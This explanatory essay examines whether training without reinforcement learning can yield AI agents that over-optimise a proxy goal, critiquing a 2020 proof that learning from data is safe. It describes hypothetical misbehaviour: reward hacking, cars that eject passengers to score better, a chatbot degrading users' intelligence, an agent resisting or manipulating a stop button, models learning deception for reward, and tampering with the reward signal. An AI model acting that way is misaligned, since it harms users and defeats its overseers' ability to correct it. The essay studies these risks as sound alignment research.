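# Can deep learning without reinforcement learning produce agents that over-optimise a goal?

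## The question and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a score instead of writing the behaviour by hand, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to improve that score. Most such training is either supervised learning or reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised learning trains a network to match the answers given in a fixed dataset. In RL, the system acts, receives a reward based on the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward.

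A long-standing worry about AI is that a machine given a badly specified goal will pursue it too hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, use a standard example based on the film *Fantasia*. A robot has to fill a cauldron, and its reward is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The robot may flood the whole workplace, because adding more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. Some researchers hold that this failure is specific to reinforcement learning (RL), and that a network that only predicts or imitates is safe from it. On that view, the danger begins when such a network becomes more capable and its training switches to RL. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this sequence as dangerous, with a company building a decent product from data, releasing it, and letting it keep learning from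 experience in the real world. Whether the switch to RL is what makes training unsafe depends on what the two kinds of training do, and on what it means for a network to pursue a goal.

### Two training objectives

In the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, supervised learning looks for the function *h* that solves

$$\arg\min_{h \in H} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \left[ \ell(x, y, h(x)) \right]$$

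Here *x* is an input and *y* is the right answer to it. *D* is the distribution the examples come from, which fixes how often each pair of input and answer occurs. *H* is the set of functions the learner can choose from, and *h*(*x*) is the answer that one of them gives. The loss *ℓ* is a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and 𝔼 is an average over examples. The formula describes finding the function in *H* whose answers are least wrong on average.

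For a language model, *x* is a stretch of text with a word missing and *y* is the missing word. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the missing word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, which counts as a form of supervised learning.

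RL has a different formula:

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\pi} \left[ R(\tau) \right]$$

The policy *π* is the rule, in practice a network, that maps what the system observes to what it does, and *Π* is the set of available policies. *τ* is a whole sequence of alternating world states and actions. *R* gives each sequence a reward. If the task is to fetch a cup of coffee, the reward can be higher the sooner the cup arrives. *P*<sub>π</sub> is the distribution over sequences that *π* produces. The probability of one sequence is the product, over all its steps, of the probabilities that the world passed into that state, that the system observed what it did, and that the policy chose that action.

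The main difference between the two formulas is the subscript in *P*<sub>π</sub>. *D* does not depend on *h*, so a network that answers badly gets the same next example as one that answers well. *P*<sub>π</sub> changes with the policy, which means an agent can score higher by acting to bring up better states. Minimising a loss and maximising a reward differ only by a minus sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this by treating supervised learning as a degenerate case of RL. They make each state a pair (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D* whatever the policy does and set the reward to minus the average loss, which turns the RL formula into the supervised one. They also use the fact that the learner cannot affect which examples come up to derive a theorem that learning from data is safe.

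*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers against treating RL on language models as ordinary fine-tuning with a different loss. The policy learns from its own samples, so its training data change as the policy changes.

### What counts as goal-directed

A trained network does not necessarily pursue anything, even though both formulas contain something to optimise. The loss is part of the training procedure, which uses it to adjust the weights. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs may have a very low loss, but it does nothing to get easier photographs.

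A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about, and adapts them when circumstances change so that it still reaches the outcome. This suggests testing a system by changing its circumstances and observing whether it adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this idea. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same if somebody widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it will pick another price once it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price.

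Under this definition, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the people who design it, because the thermostat alone would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say most RL policies are not agents on their own either, because their weights are frozen after training and they would need retraining to adapt if their actions had different effects. So even RL does not guarantee a goal-directed network in this sense. Language models are harder to classify, because they still read new information in their input after their weights are frozen. A coding model that gets an error message about a missing file may look for the file elsewhere, which is the relevant kind of adaptation, however the model was trained.

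Goal-directedness can also come in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, cheese is either to the left or to the right of a mouse. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. They also prove that a system scores 0 with respect to anything it cannot affect.

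Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective quantity. The same walk through the maze fits a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, one that wants any cheese, and one that just wants not to be hungry. They conclude that a goal-directedness score only shows how well a formal model fits the system it models. The objection seems strongest against attributing one precise goal. It is weaker against the rougher claim that the mouse turns left when the cheese is on the left, which is often enough for questions of safety.

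A model's internals may also be worth examining alongside its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal while they varied the grid's size, the density of obstacles and the structure of the goals. The model did worse as the task got harder, but its performance held up under changes that didn't affect difficulty. Inside the network they found a coarse map of the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with it. They take this as support for examining both internals and behaviour.

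### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal, usually called a proxy, so hard that results on the goal itself get worse. Suppose a hospital wants to treat its patients sooner and measures success by how much its waiting list shrinks. It has five possible plans, each with a proxy score for how much it shrinks the list and a true value for how much it helps patients.

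| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Send reminders so that fewer people miss appointments | 3 | 3 |
| Open clinics on Saturdays | 5 | 5 |
| Move simple operations to a day unit | 7 | 6 |
| Refuse new referrals for three months | 8 | 2 |
| Delete the list | 10 | 0 |

A weak search looks at the first three plans and picks the one with the highest proxy score, the day unit, which has a proxy score of 7 and a true value of 6. An exhaustive search applies the same rule to all five plans and picks deleting the list, which has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 0. Picking a plan at random would give a true value of 3.2 on average, so a little search is much better than none, but a complete search is worse. Among the first three plans, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a hospital that had tried only those would have decent evidence that its measure worked.

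This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. The gap is −1 for the day unit and −10 for deleting the list. The problem is that the proxy ranks deletion above the day unit, even though deletion has a lower true value.

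*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with probabilities. A generator produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature and is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the third output gets the highest reward despite being the least acceptable. It rarely appears in everyday samples, so the reward looks sensible. The probability that it appears at least once is about 18% in ten draws and about 87% in a hundred.

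The harm from over-optimising a proxy depends on its errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out a result about the tail of these errors, meaning how often very large errors occur compared with very large true successes. As the tail gets heavier, strong optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example of useless optimisation. In its experiment with RL on legal reasoning models, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over some 15,000 reward calls while the true reward hovered around zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises a harmful case found by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which enough optimisation against an imperfect model of human preference eventually lowered the score that a better model gave.

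Both measured cases involve training a model on a reward. The hospital table example requires neither reward training nor a neural network. It requires a flawed measure, a bad plan among the available options, and a search strong enough to find that plan. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the research on Goodhart's law similarly: the gap between the proxy and the intended goal widens with optimisation pressure, and it comes from the proxy, not the optimiser's intent. That pressure can come from RL, or from sampling many answers from a model and keeping the one with the best score.

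### How developers train a frontier model

The most capable language models of 2026 are trained first without reinforcement learning (RL) and then with it. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, before RL. It keeps the same prediction loss but trains on example responses, so that the model answers questions where a base model might merely continue the text.

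Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlines how it trained Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card, a July 2026 report on its abilities and safety. Anthropic pretrained the model on public web pages, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. It then used post-training and fine-tuning to make the model an assistant with the values Anthropic intends. Crowd workers help by choosing between outputs. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, including "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

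The reward in the RL stage can come from human approval, automatic checkers or model judges. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024, since replaced by a newer version) describes a process in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers judge them. Commonly, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict such judgements and scores the responses, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from a reference model. Automatic checkers run tests on code or compare an answer with the key. A model judge is another language model that grades the output against written criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats all three as sources of proxy rewards, so the score from any of them can improve without the intended goal being met, as in the example of the hospital's waiting list.

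A frontier model without any RL is therefore hard to find. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 flagship, names RL alongside pretraining and alignment as the work behind the model. If such a model pursues a goal too hard, we cannot tell from its behaviour alone which stage was responsible. Training on synthetic data can also involve RL indirectly. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another with a supervised learning objective, but the other model may itself have been trained with RL.

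The evidence therefore has to be indirect. It comes from theory, from models that had no RL (usually older or smaller ones), and from comparisons between models or between stages of training. In one such comparison, Anthropic reports that it trained Claude on documents resembling ordinary pretraining text, including stories about AIs behaving admirably, and that the improvement in behaviour survived the RL that followed. At least some of what a model learns through prediction therefore remains after RL.

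### Two questions in one

To ask whether deep learning without RL can produce agents that over-optimise a goal is to ask both whether such training can produce goal pursuit at all and whether it can produce pursuit competent enough to be dangerous.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) distinguish a policy that acts incompetently in an unfamiliar situation from one that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Their example of the second is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Keys were scarce during training. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough for the boxes. That agent was trained by RL, but Ngo and colleagues leave open whether goals could also form in a network trained only by supervised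 learning, such as a language model that learned to mimic goal-directed people. They say a network has a goal only if it represents possible outcomes, represents which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to pick plans that lead to the outcomes it favours.

Having a goal is separate from being competent at pursuing it. In the hospital example, an agent with a flawed goal but a weak search opens a day unit, which nobody objects to. Someone could therefore accept that imitation gives a network goals and still think the danger requires RL, because only RL makes the search strong enough to reach the fifth plan. Someone else could think that prediction alone makes a network competent enough to describe the fifth plan in detail, but gives it no inclination to carry the plan out. The danger would then depend on what people attach to the network, such as a prompt that gives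 it a goal or a program that picks among its answers by score.

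## The 2020 argument that learning from data is safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the danger begins with RL, and they offer a proof that learning without it is safe. When they wrote their paper in April 2020, theorists had worried for nearly two decades about machines that pursue badly specified goals, but most people who built AI systems had ignored the problem. They suggest that this was partly because it seemed to concern far more advanced machines, and partly because theorists had defined it so broadly that every technology suffered from it. They therefore look for a narrower definition that excludes most machine learning and covers only the part that deserves alarm.

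### Two methods, each with a ceiling

They divide the field into "learning from data", which covers supervised and self-supervised learning, and "learning from experience", which is RL. By 2020, learning from data often beat people on standard tests if the task was narrow and had a large dataset. RL had its great successes in games such as Go, where a simulator can contain all the rules and a program can practise as much as needed.

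Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that more data and computing power alone would get either learning from data or RL to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that carries its competence from one domain to another. Learning from data needs too many examples or too much computation, and human experts still have to model the problem. RL needs a simulator, and human conversation is much harder to simulate than Go.

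They saw the danger in combining learning from data with RL. A product trained on data would be released and then improved by RL, with the real world taking the place of the missing simulator. The product could be well short of AGI, and the public might never see the reward. They stressed that this required no scientific advance, because the data, computing power and algorithms of 2020 were enough.

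Their first example is a fleet of self-driving cars that drive safely but not expertly. The company improves them by RL with this reward:

$$R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c$$

The safety term *R*<sub>s</sub> is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. The usefulness term *R*<sub>u</sub> is minus the car's average shortfall below the speed limit. The comfort term *R*<sub>c</sub> penalises jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The constants *c* weight the terms. In this hypothetical, all the cars stop one day. The puzzled passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the speed limit.

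The empty car scores better than one that carries passengers. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h everywhere and a car spends a tenth of its time standing still to let people in and out. Its usefulness term is −10 even if it drives at the limit the rest of the time, and each stop also lowers its comfort score. An empty car that never stops scores almost zero on all three terms, and zero is the maximum. The designers forgot to reward carrying passengers. They could add a term for that, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a strong enough optimiser to find another gap. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) makes the same point about real cars, saying that programmers' lists of what a car should take into account always end up incomplete.

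In the second example, a company trains a chatbot on masses of text from the web, releases it to hundreds of millions of people, and then uses RL to make them happy. The system may learn that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and steer its conversations to make them so. A slow decline in intelligence would be less obvious than a highway full of empty cars, and could take a generation to notice, if anyone noticed.

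Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue in *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, the slides of a talk on the paper, that a stop button would not necessarily help. A system that loses reward when someone presses the button has a reason to prevent them from pressing it. If the designers add a large reward for being stopped, the system will press the button itself. If the designers prevent that, it can manipulate a person into pressing the button. The researchers conclude that the problem is unsolvable for AGI.

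### What counts as strategic

Almost any invention can do harm that its makers did not foresee. Combustion engines warm the climate, for example, and binge viewing followed after Netflix trained a recommendation system on viewing records. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such harm "agnostic" because the change in the world came after the optimisation and was not part of it. They call misalignment "strategic" when the learner changes the distribution of events in the world during optimisation to get more reward, and they argue that only this kind is specific to AI.

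To make this precise, they define an alignment verifier, a function *R*<sub>a</sub> that takes a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. The verifier receives the states but not the actions. For the cars, it would receive the positions of vehicles and people over time, without the steering commands. A distribution *P* over sequences is δ-aligned if

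$$P[R_a(\bar{s}) = 1] \geq 1 - \delta$$

where *s̄* is a sequence drawn from *P*. If δ is 0.001, at most one sequence in a thousand may be bad.

These two definitions are enough to state the usual version of the alignment problem. A reward function is aligned if every policy whose reward is within some margin ε of the maximum produces a δ-aligned distribution. Designers could in principle repair almost any reward function by adding an enormous penalty whenever the verifier returns 0, but people have only an intuitive idea of what the verifier should accept, and nobody knows how to write it as a program.

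They reject this version as too broad. The self-driving cars could work exactly as intended and still put professional drivers out of work, leading to unrest. The verifier returns 0 for a society in unrest, so this definition would attribute the 0 to the cars' reward function, even though the unrest is an effect of automation.

Their replacement uses a buffered environment, a second and usually simpler world with the same observations and actions as the real one but different states. A mapping turns each real state into a buffered one. For example, a driving simulator is a buffered environment that keeps the positions of the cars and leaves out the labour market. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and its final policy produces a δ-aligned distribution there. That policy may still cause harm in the real world. They class any such harm as a butterfly effect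 or as malicious use, because the learner's objective involved only the buffered world.

### Theorem 1 on a dataset of two examples

Theorem 1 states that learning from data is non-strategic. The proof recasts supervised learning as RL in the way described earlier. At every step, the environment picks one of the *m* training examples uniformly at random. The state is the pair (*x*, *y*), but the network observes only *x*, and its action is its answer *h*(*x*). The reward is again minus the average loss.

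For a sequence of *T* steps, the probability of drawing any particular series of examples is

$$P_h\left[(x_{i_1}, y_{i_1}), \ldots, (x_{i_T}, y_{i_T})\right] = \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^T$$

The network *h* does not appear on the right-hand side because its answers never change which examples come up. The verifier receives only states, which here are the examples, so the chance that it returns 1 is the same for every network. If the distribution of examples was initially aligned, it stays aligned whichever network the training selects, which completes the proof.

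A dataset could contain two examples, a picture of a red light labelled "stop" and a picture of a green light labelled "go". One network gets both right, while another outputs "go" for every picture.

| Example drawn | Probability | Careful network | Reckless network | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1/2 | stop | go | (red light, stop) |
| Green light | 1/2 | go | go | (green light, go) |

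If the reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the careful network has an average reward of 0 and the reckless one has −1/2, so training would favour the careful network. But the last column is the same for both. For either network, there are four possible series of examples over two steps, each with a probability of 1/4. The verifier therefore has to give both networks the same verdict, and under Theorem 1 the network that drives through red lights counts as safe, as does the one that stops.

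### When answers become actions

The theorem does establish that a network training on a fixed dataset cannot lower its loss by changing the world, so training never rewards it for doing so. This holds only as long as the dataset is fixed. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that past research often assumed independent data and ignored how algorithms affect the data.

If the reckless network controls a car and answers "go" at a red light, the next image from the camera may show the side of a lorry. What the network observes now depends on what it did, so the equation in the proof no longer describes its situation. In *4 AI revolutions in AI happened in the last 4 years*, slides from a later talk, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that driving has this property. They call it a closed loop, because a car that pushes into a lane changes what the other drivers do.

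People have connected such networks to actions for years. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* covers MineRL, a contest to train agents to find a diamond in the video game *Minecraft* using recordings of human players, with limits on computing power and practice in the game. No team found a diamond. The second-placed team used pure imitation learning and scored 42.41 points, while the best team with pure RL came eighth with 8.25. The contest shows that a policy trained without RL can take long series of actions in a world that responds to them. It does not show which method is better in general, because the limit on practice probably hurt RL more than imitation.

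Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would class any harm from such a policy as a butterfly effect or misuse, since it happens outside the buffered environment. That seems right for binge viewing but wrong for a policy that picks its actions because of their effects, which is what they meant by "strategic". Their informal account concerns intention, whereas their formal definition depends only on what the verifier would accept inside the buffer. Theorem 1 shows that training does not reward changing the world, but it does not show whether the trained policy will pursue a goal once it can act.

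A ruthless trader might spread false rumours and buy up rivals' supplies. If a company records every market situation he faces (*x*) and what he does (*y*), then trains a network to match him, the recordings are a fixed dataset, so Theorem 1 applies. The verifier also receives the *y* values, so it could fail the network because of the trader's conduct. But it would then also have to fail a network that answers "do nothing" in every situation, because it never receives the network's own answers. If the verdict instead depends only on what happens in the buffered world, where a computer draws records from a file, nothing bad happens and the trader's imitator counts as non-strategic. The paper makes no exception for the content of the data, so this second reading is probably the intended one. On either reading, the verdict doesn't depend on what the network learned, so the theorem can't show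 whether it picked up the trader's aims or only the surface pattern of his trades.

The same proof also applies to some RL. Suppose a developer has a fixed list of prompts, lets a chatbot write one reply to each, and uses RL to reinforce the replies that a reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action. The replies never affect which prompt comes next, and the verifier receives only prompts, so every step of the proof holds. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation when training against a learned model of human preference. The proof depends on whether outputs affect later inputs during training, which is a different distinction from the one between supervised learning and RL.

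### Checking a policy by sampling

For RL in a simulator, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a direct check of what the policy does. They assume that a person who watches a sequence in the buffered environment can tell whether it is aligned, and call this the human validator assumption. Theorem 2 then gives the number of sequences to watch. Choose a tolerated rate of bad sequences δ and a tolerated risk of error ν. If a person watches at least

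$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

random sequences and finds nothing wrong with any of them, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator with a confidence of at least 1 − ν. For ν = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the logarithm of 20 is about 2.996, and dividing by 0.001 gives 2,996 sequences.

The proof bounds the chance that a bad policy passes. Let δ′ be the policy's true rate of bad sequences, and suppose it is higher than δ. All *n* samples look fine with probability (1 − δ′)<sup>n</sup>, and

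$$(1-\delta')^n \leq e^{-\delta' n} \leq e^{-\delta n} \leq \nu$$

The first step uses the inequality 1 − *x* ≤ *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. The paper misprints this as *e*<sup>*x*</sup> ≤ 1 − *x*, which is false for every positive *x* (*x* = 1 would give 2.72 ≤ 0). The correct inequality gives the stated result, so the misprint doesn't affect the theorem.

A policy that goes wrong once in 500 sequences has about a 0.25% chance of passing all 2,996 checks. One that goes wrong once in 10,000 passes about 74% of the time, as it should, because it meets the chosen standard of one in a thousand. That standard may be too low, since it still allows a thousand bad sequences in every million, and the company in the example has millions of cars. Bringing δ down to one in a million at the same confidence would require checking about three million sequences without finding a fault.

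The guarantee also covers only what the simulator contains and what a person can recognise. If the chatbot's simulator has no variable for intelligence, the validator will watch cheerful conversations and approve them all. The paper calls this the matrix problem, after the film in which people live in a false world without knowing it, and leaves it to future work. In later slides, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note the practical difficulty that someone has to validate the simulator. Their proposal for cars relies on a separate safety rule. If the gap to the car in front becomes too short for safe braking, the rule overrides the driving policy and applies the brakes. This lets engineers use any driving policy, however they trained it.

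Theorem 2 likewise does not depend on how the policy was produced. A person could apply the same check to a driver trained by imitation, and in a simulator with traffic lights it would quickly catch the reckless network. The check therefore shows what the policy does when its outputs have consequences, which Theorem 1 does not address. Yet the paper requires the check only for RL and declares learning from data safe without it. It calls RL in the real world categorically unsafe, partly because collecting the sequences for a person to inspect could itself be dangerous.

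### The premise about narrow tasks

Theorem 1 holds however capable the network is, but some of the paper's reassurance depends on the network's capability. The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset. This matters less if learning from data produces only narrow systems, because a program that only recognises traffic lights, for example, can fail in only a limited number of ways.

A month after the paper appeared, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They trained it only to predict text, then gave it dozens of tasks, including translation, arithmetic and answering questions, without changing its weights. Each prompt contained an instruction and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model continued the text. Doing a task this way is called in-context learning. According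 to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3's smaller predecessor, GPT-2, had already shown some potential for it.

GPT-3 scored 53.7% on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with no worked examples and 65.2% with several. The average college applicant scored 57%. On trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with several examples and beat models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. It could use an invented word in a sentence after reading one definition. Brown and colleagues also asked people whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or a human, and the people answered correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

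GPT-3 also struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had left some test questions in its training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Answering a trivia question is also very different from carrying out a plan over weeks. Still, a single network trained only on prediction did many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do, so the premise about narrow tasks had failed very soon after it was published.

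Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept much of this in their later slides. They observe that nobody trained large language models to reason, and guess that the ability came from training on computer code. They also expect robots that people can instruct to do new tasks unlike those in their training. But the slides still list learning from data as "safe". That is consistent with Theorem 1, which holds for a network of any ability. It is harder to reconcile with the argument for ignoring what happens outside the buffer, because a system that follows instructions in unfamiliar situations can do much more there than a classifier can. It is hard to tell how capable a system trained only on prediction could become, since developers now add RL to all their strongest models.

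Their prediction about combining the methods was more accurate, since frontier models are now trained with both in that order. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect this, arguing that systems limited to prediction and advice will be less capable and less valuable than RL agents that act on their own. The chatbot example was also fairly accurate, because a reward for pleasing people resembles the human approval that developers now use as a reward.

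The 2020 scenario, however, had a finished product learning from the public after release, while the training that Anthropic and OpenAI describe takes place largely before release. In the paper's terms, much of this training is learning in a buffered environment. It is therefore not covered by the outright ban on RL in the real world, but by the conditional verdict, which requires a validator who can recognise a bad result. But Ngo and colleagues argue that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people to get higher reward, and their argument does not require the models to learn from live users.

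### An earlier dispute about RL in risk scenarios

People had argued about the role of RL long before 2020. In *Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had described a problem as "general to supervised learning and reinforcement". Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

About ten years later, an essay called *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* complained that nearly all stories about dangerous AI assume a machine controlled entirely by RL. The essay argued that no such machine could exist. Rewards in real life often arrive years after the actions that earned them, so a learner cannot tell which actions to reinforce, and the computing power required would grow explosively as tasks became harder. It estimated that an artificial rat able to survive in the real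 world would need more than all the processing power on the planet. For other kinds of machine, it offered what it considered an easy remedy, a top-level goal that limits how far instrumental goals such as gaining power can override everything else. According to the essay, opponents always responded to this proposal by switching to discussing an AI that had developed by RL, in which no programmer could insert such a goal.

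Several readers replied that the argument for AI risk does not depend on RL. One checked the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, and the passages on RL in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and found RL described only as one possible ingredient. Another argued that any system with preferences about the world can fail in the same ways, whether it maximises a utility function, learns by RL, or decides by a vote among sub-agents. A third objected to the remedy, arguing that "power" is too abstract to program. For example, a designer limiting a chess program's power would have to decide whether using the queen is too much.

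The replies have the stronger logic. A system that chooses actions by their expected results will choose badly if it ranks those results badly, however it acquired the ranking. But the replies do not show that supervised learning produces such a system, which is the point in dispute. The essay's forecast about RL was wrong, since RL is now a standard part of training the most capable models. Its claim that most of the intelligence would have to come from other methods was closer to the truth, because language models got much of their breadth from prediction before RL refined it.

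Some of the essay's critics also misjudged later developments. One wrote that a neural network cannot play a video game without RL on top, but the imitation learners in the *Minecraft* contest went on to do so. Another mentioned a robot that copies people by always taking the action it predicts it is most likely to take, and doubted anyone would build one. A base model connected to tools does roughly this, since each action is a likely continuation of text that people wrote.

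## What each kind of training rewards

Theorem 1 holds because a network's answers never affect which examples come next during training. This is also true of the weight updates in language model pretraining, but not of those in RL.

### Two gradients

Training follows a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises some quantity fastest. In pretraining that quantity is the log-probability of the training text. For a text with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the gradient is

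$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x*<sub>t</sub> for the token at position *t*, and *x*<sub><t</sub> for all the tokens before it. Training on each term raises the probability of the token that came next in the dataset. Every token the network reads as context also comes from the dataset. If the network predicts the fifth token badly, it still reads the correct fifth token when it predicts the sixth.

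REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method in RL, uses almost the same sum:

$$\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The network now generates the tokens itself, and *G*<sub>t</sub> is the total reward it receives from position *t* onwards. Every token gets credit for whatever reward follows it, even hundreds of tokens later.

A dataset of two-token texts shows the difference. Half the texts begin with A and half with B. The next token is always C after A, and D or E with equal probability after B. Suppose the network has already learned what follows each letter, and let *p* be the probability it gives to A as the first token. Its loss on the second token is 0 after A and 0.69 after B, which averages 0.35. Changing *p* does not change that average, because half the texts begin with B whatever the network predicts.

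In the RL version, the network writes the first token, the world supplies the second by the same rule, and the reward is minus the loss on the second token. This reward is 0 if the network writes A and −0.69 if it writes B. If the network computes *p* from a single score *z* by the usual formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>), training changes *z*, on average, in proportion to ½ − *p* under prediction and 0.69*p*(1 − *p*) under RL.

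| Current probability of A | Push under prediction | Push under RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.17 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | +0.06 |

Prediction training moves *p* back to 0.5 whether it starts above or below. RL raises *p* from any value between 0 and 1, so the network ends up almost always writing A. This makes the RL network's own future output easier to predict, which prediction training could not have rewarded.

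### Looking ahead without steering

The text used in pretraining exists before the network makes any prediction, so nothing in training favours a prediction because of what it would cause. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this consequence-blindness. If the trained network also ignores the effects of its outputs, it has no use for instrumental goals such as gaining computing power or avoiding shutdown, which help only a system that takes into account what they lead to.

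Pretraining still rewards looking ahead in some ways. Predicting the next move in a record of a chess game is easier if the network works out how the opponent will respond several moves later. In a language model, later positions in a text can also use values that the network computed at earlier ones. The gradient from the loss at position 20 therefore adjusts the computation at position 5 to make it more useful for position 20. If capacity is limited, the network may lose a little accuracy on token 5 to gain more on token 20. The post's example is a text that begins with "The Eiffel Tower". The network starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location straight away, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

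The post also mentions informal experiments that blocked this backward flow in networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Blocking it barely reduced performance at the smallest size, but the loss increased as the networks grew. The post gives no figures and says these results should not be treated as strong evidence.

Preparing to predict a later token is still different from choosing an earlier token to make the later one easier to predict. A reader's comment under the post illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A stronger part of a network has to output the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part has to output the eleventh, 89. The stronger part could write 55.0000000000034, putting the ninth number in the decimals so that the weaker part only has to add 55 and 34. Prediction training never rewards this, because the weaker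 part receives the correct "55" from the dataset, not the stronger part's output, and the extra decimals make the first prediction worse.

RL on a language model removes this barrier. Another reader pointed out under the same post that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is trained with RL on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its own input, and training rewards the token according to the success of the final answer. In longer tasks, tokens are rewarded for results that come even later.

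According to the post, a short-sighted training objective may still produce a far-sighted network. For example, a network that predicts power-seeking people will predict power-seeking actions. *Partial Agency* also mentions that an optimiser inside the network could have longer-term values but give short-sighted answers on the training data. Consequence-blindness therefore removes one reason to expect instrumental goals but doesn't rule them out.

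### Interfering with the reward

If actions get credit for later reward, an agent can also earn credit by changing how the reward reaches it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would do this and that humanity would probably not survive it. A summary of their paper for general readers in The Conversation illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

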